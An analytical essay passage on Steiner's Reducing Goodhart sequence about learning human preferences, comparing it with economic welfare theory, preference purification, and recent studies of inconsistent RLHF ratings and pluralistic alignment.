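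Steiner rejects plain averaging because it suits a different kind of uncertainty. If one of the ten models were correct and we didn't know which, a one-in-ten chance of a meal worth 1,000 might be an excellent gamble. But he denies that any model is the correct one, so the high rating doesn't represent a chance of getting a meal that good. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he says that "there is no indescribable heavenworld" in the strange situations where models of our preferences disagree. He thinks the idea of human preferences stops working there.

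The case for caution doesn't depend on denying that True Values exist. In the comments on the third post, Steiner agreed with a reader that choosing the option with the highest estimated rating wouldn't be a mistake if all the estimates were equally noisy. But they aren't, because models fitted to the same data tend to agree near that data and diverge far from it. Correcting for this means staying close to the data, which someone who believes in True Values can also do. The two views differ more over whether further evidence could show whether the tenth model was right. A believer can hope that it will, while Steiner thinks there may be no fact of the matter.

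Another reader suggested building this by training several models of a person's values from different starting points and treating situations as safe to explore where the models' ratings agree. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, in which case their agreement proves little. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will start to work against what the developer intended, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. The argument measures failure against the developer's own utility, much as Absolute Goodhart does. It is still relevant to Steiner's proposal, because disagreement between models gives a warning only if at least one of them detects the problem.

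### What if every option is unfamiliar?

A reader of the last post objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if we want AIs to invent new technologies. The reader also suggested that we implicitly trust our own future preferences in strange situations because we have no alternative, and that we could trust an AI that thinks like us for similar reasons. Steiner disagreed with the second point, saying he wouldn't trust his own judgement in situations chosen to make it go wrong. He would want a trustworthy AI to examine such situations and then avoid them. The reader agreed about situations chosen in that way.

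Steiner's definition helps with some of the unfamiliar situations the future will bring, because the domain of validity depends on whether models agree about what people want, and they can agree even when something is new. For example, every reasonable model of a patient may agree that the patient wants to recover, even if the medicine is unlike any before it. But the models would probably disagree about whether a patient had survived destructive uploading. If every available option caused such disagreement, a cautious rule could still rank the options, but it could no longer keep the world inside the domain. *Goodhart: Endgame* acknowledges that refusing to leave familiar territory is a serious drawback "if we want to make renovations to the galaxy".

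In the same post, Steiner judges proposals for building safe AI by whether they respond to a wide range of human values, let people express meta-preferences, avoid pushing the world into unfamiliar states, and avoid obvious harm. Paying people to check an AI's plans very carefully works well against obvious harm when they understand the plans, but "fails dramatically" when they don't. Limiting an AI's side effects helps keep the world familiar but leaves little room for meta-preferences. Steiner thinks an AI that imitated human reasoning would do fairly well, if anyone could build it. But making it reason better than people requires deciding what counts as better, which is again a question for meta-preferences.

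### How much of this is Armstrong's?

A reader also asked how the sequence compared with the work of Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers behind the impossibility theorem. Steiner called the work "super similar". He credited Armstrong with the ideas that human preferences are under-defined, that part of Goodhart's law comes from this, and that we may simply choose a way to fill the gaps that seems good to us.

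Armstrong and Steiner differ in what they want to build. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, an earlier post by Steiner, describes Armstrong's method. It starts from partial preferences, which are simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. It places preferences about preferences above ordinary ones and combines them from the top level down, revising the procedure after each level. The result is a utility function over whole histories of the world. Steiner was more interested in finding ways for an AI to learn the whole structure of models of people than in assembling imperfect ones with existing tools. One reader suggested that Armstrong insists on a utility function because an agent that maximises one has no reason to change its own goals, which isn't true of other designs. That is an advantage if an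 AI can modify itself, and Steiner's lists of open problems include how to keep such an AI consistent.

### Open problems and later reception

Several of those problems bear on competence. Nobody knows how to make an AI favour agent-shaped models of people, or how to find such models inside a larger model of the world. *New year, new research agenda post* adds that a rule favouring them might leave too little variety among the models, and that the AI needs models whose values concern things on a human scale, such as dancing, rather than fundamental physics. Comparing preferences across models that divide up the world differently is also unsolved, and without it an AI can't reliably tell which preferences are one-sided. Designers would have to decide which judgements about bias to build in at the start, and how to turn an inferred meta-preference into a change in the rules. In the fourth post,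 Steiner observed that language models were good at stating meta-preferences, but that it was hard to get one to change its model of a person after it read how that person wanted to be modelled.

Steiner's sequence attracted modest attention. On the Alignment Forum, the introduction has a score of 22, and "Competent Preferences" has a score of 14 and two comments. He continued the argument in December 2022 with a short post advising readers to talk about "the human's utility function" less, which drew 22 comments on LessWrong.

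Steiner later wrote "I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence" in a LessWrong comment on Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024). A reader who had just read the sequence replied that it was excellent and reached about the same conclusion as one of their own posts. The reader compared learning human values to research in a soft science, where people run experiments and don't trust a model outside the range where they've tested it.

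## How have others sorted the preferences that count from those that do not?

Economists faced a version of Steiner's problem before he did. They usually judge whether a policy makes people better off by what those people would choose, but choices can change with the wording of a question or the time of day. Neither the economists nor the AI researchers who have since taken up the question were responding to Steiner, so the comparisons with him are not their own.

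### Choices that nothing contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a cautious rule. One option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The rule covers every situation the economist judges relevant, including situations that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as which option is labeled the default. If the person's choices conflict, the rule leaves the two options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel proved, under weak assumptions, that these rankings are never circular. They also proved that any other rule that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options.

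Someone might order fruit over cake a day ahead, then choose the cake at the table. You could trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation, or the later one because only then could they fully appreciate the cake. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't show which one to trust.

Their rule resembles Steiner's use of one-sided competent preferences, since both rely on cases where the evidence points one way, but it is much less tolerant of exceptions. The person who took two bananas 95% of the time took only one on ten of 200 occasions, and those ten choices stop the rule from ranking two bananas above one. Under Steiner's score, they count as ordinary lapses. But Bernheim and Rangel can easily handle the reversed banana-lover, who wants one banana and keeps failing to get it, because they define welfare by choice itself and never have to say what the person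 was trying to do.

They lose some of this protection when they allow economists to discard choices made by people who misunderstood their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know that traffic comes from the right. Few people would object to ignoring that choice, but an economist needs some judgement, and evidence beyond the choices themselves, to call it a mistake.

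Bernheim and Rangel also considered letting people resolve conflicts among their choices by choosing which ones should count, which is close to what Steiner wants from meta-preferences. They rejected the idea because this would be just another choice, made at a particular time and in a particular setting. Giving it authority over the others would require a further choice, and so on "with no logical stopping point". Steiner's procedure avoids this regress only because designers pick the rules it starts from.

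### A rational agent inside the person

Economists more commonly treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen if they had reasoned properly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its actions. They consider Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which discards suspect choices, to be similar.

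Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and some money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is mistaken. Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who tends to take whichever food a cafeteria displays most prominently, and ask whether the position of the cream cake would still affect him if he had Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. They argue that it is a misconception to blame such effects on errors of reasoning. If they are right, better reasoning won't necessarily remove the effects.

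This is close to Steiner's attack on True Values, because both reject the idea that a consistent set of preferences lies hidden beneath what people do. Both also accept that some mistakes are clear. Infante and colleagues allow that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has probably made a mistake, much as Steiner says that the Coast Runners programmers chose the wrong reward. But Steiner keeps part of what they criticise, because he would let an AI discount a craving as long as the person wants the AI to model them that way. A later paper, *The econ within or the econ above*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which is roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes. It argues that this kind of rationality requires no inner agent.

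### Asking the same person twice

The question matters in practice for language models because developers train them partly on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's responses, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model.

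Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that the human ratings used in RLHF always express preferences. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes because the person has no real opinion on the question.

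Ghafouri and colleagues looked for something similar in AI training by examining two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to an AI are. They used a program that compares sentences by meaning to find similar prompts rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within a person. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

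Both counts include differences that may be reasonable. Of the 136 pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical replies. In the others, the person may have given different scores because one reply was better. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers expected different scores for four of them, for example because one prompt asked for more graphic detail. Judging from the appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction they expected.

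A stricter count leaves 78 of the 673, or 12%. In 47 of these, someone scored two equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words. In the other 31, someone rated the prompt that the researchers considered milder as more harmful, by over 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median rater in PRISM was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. However, an appendix table lists 43,933 similar PRISM pairs instead of 683, at the same similarity threshold, and 55% of those are inconsistent. The median seems to come from this larger pool, although Ghafouri and colleagues don't say so. If these pairs were also matched on prompts but not on replies, many of them may compare a good answer with a bad one. The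 56% would then be weak evidence that the typical rater lacks stable views.

In each of 44 cases from PRISM, one person gave different scores to an identical prompt and reply from the same model. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand into four types and suggested how developers should treat each.

| Type | Cases | Example, with one person's scores | Suggested treatment |
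|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference, formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The AI merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
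| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The AI agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange. This partly explains why all 18 cases of small talk were classed as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 involving opinions, contested values or tasks such as writing a story were. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same scores. They also examined only inconsistent repeats, so the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves when they see the same thing twice.

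A non-attitude is much like an incompetent preference in Steiner's sense. It shifts with order and wording and explains little else. But Steiner's score depends only on prediction, so nobody would have to decide which preferences are plausible. Assuming that the first rater likes the greeting predicts almost nothing about scores of 10, 50 and 100. The person who rated the answer about Kanye may still care predictably about both balance and evasiveness, and a model that included both concerns might explain these scores and many others.

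Answers that vary can still carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks one reply over another in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. In the banana example, taking two bananas in 75% of 200 choices would score about +18, so that preference would also count as competent.

They come closest to Steiner when they conclude that in many areas people have no preference until someone asks about it. Yet in their formal framework, each person has a hidden preference for or against each item, or no preference at all, and a good question should uncover any preference that exists. Steiner would presumably object to that too, since he treats even a stable preference as part of a model of the person.

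### What a filter for consistency changes

Ghafouri and colleagues then used a different measure to look at what would happen if developers discounted inconsistent raters. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the average variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, and a lower ratio counts as greater consistency.

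The more consistent half of the raters judged content about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the other half. It doesn't give a figure for a random half, so some of the flips may come from having fewer raters to draw on.

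A developer who used this filter to remove noise would therefore also make the system stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the inconsistent ratings as biased towards permissiveness, but without an independent measure of harm, the data show only that the two groups differ. Ordinary checks for bias might not reveal the change. Age, education, income, politics and religion barely predicted who would be consistent, so a filtered panel could have the same demographic make-up as the original and still reach different verdicts.

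The measure may also penalise careful raters. In an invented example, two people rate five prompts about self-harm that range from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions. One gives scores of 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80 (variance 14), and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 (variance 800). If random sets of either person's scores have an average variance of 800, the ratios are about 0.02 and 1. The second person may have judged each prompt by its severity while the first reacted to the topic, yet the second person's ratio is what random answers would produce. Competence could distinguish careful rating from random answering, because a model in which the second person cares about severity would predict their scores well.

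Other parts of the evidence are thin. A single researcher decided which PluriHarms prompts were equivalent, and a follow-up survey on wording had only 15 participants. Nobody has yet shown that filtering these ratings produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call the question open.

Consistency checks also can't detect when raters interpret a question differently from each other, if each rater sticks to one interpretation. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while rating different things. Detecting this requires other methods, such as asking raters how they understood the question.

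The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend letting people answer "unsure".

### Disagreement worth keeping

In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) consider differences between people rather than inconsistency within one person. They think developers should treat preserving these differences as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They distinguish legitimate disagreement from errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, but admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

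Developers often reduce such ratings to a single label. Xu and colleagues want developers to recruit raters who reflect the population an AI will serve, and to publish each person's ratings. They suggest that a system that has to give one answer could also record the competing views, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions.

Steiner also wants to keep several interpretations instead of averaging them. But he counts disagreement among similar people as a sign that a preference is incompetent, whereas Xu and colleagues see disagreement as an expression of human values. The two positions are compatible if people disagree for reasons that an observer can learn. If a religious rater and a secular rater give opposite answers, and each would give the same answer next month, both preferences can be competent. But if two similar people disagree and each changes their answer next month,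 there may be no difference in values to preserve.

Asking people twice would therefore help a developer protect minority views. Dropping everyone with a high inconsistency ratio could exclude such views, since in PluriHarms it would remove many of the more permissive raters.

### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong target even when they are stable. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason, so it gives an AI little guidance about new situations. On this account, people evaluate the options by values such as health or honesty, weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. Sometimes they can't. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equal.

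Steiner would probably agree with much of this, since he too rejects a single utility function and wants an AI to learn how people reconcile competing wants. The paper also develops his requirement that models include human limitations, proposing that an AI should assume people make rational use of limited time, memory and attention. This could explain many biases without listing each one, and it may rule out the reversed explanations that a preference for simplicity can't. But it would do so by assuming that people are broadly trying to get what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't establish this.

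Such assumptions matter a great deal when an AI infers a person's values from their choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave nine language models examples of a user whose choices always combined a value, such as avoiding harm, with a superficial feature, such as formal language. The models then had to predict what the user would choose when one option had the value and the other had the feature, much as swapping the plates separates a preference for two bananas from a habit of going right. On average, they predicted that the user would follow the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The user's earlier choices fit both predictions equally well, so to favour the value, a model has to assume that values carry over to new choices better than superficial features do.

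The clearest disagreement with Steiner is about how an AI should use what it learns. He wants it to act on a person's preferences, interpreted as that person would want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends that an AI follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Such an assistant might describe the options to someone who wants both bacon and a slimmer waist, and leave the choice to them, without deciding which want is the real one.

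But someone still has to ask people which standards they accept, and their answers may be as unstable as their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues raise this problem for constitutional AI, in which written principles guide a model's training. People may endorse a principle they have never seriously considered, and their support may change with its wording, such as "AI should be honest" or "AI should not deceive users". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking about the same principle in different words, and checking whether people who endorse a principle still follow it when it conflicts with something else they want.
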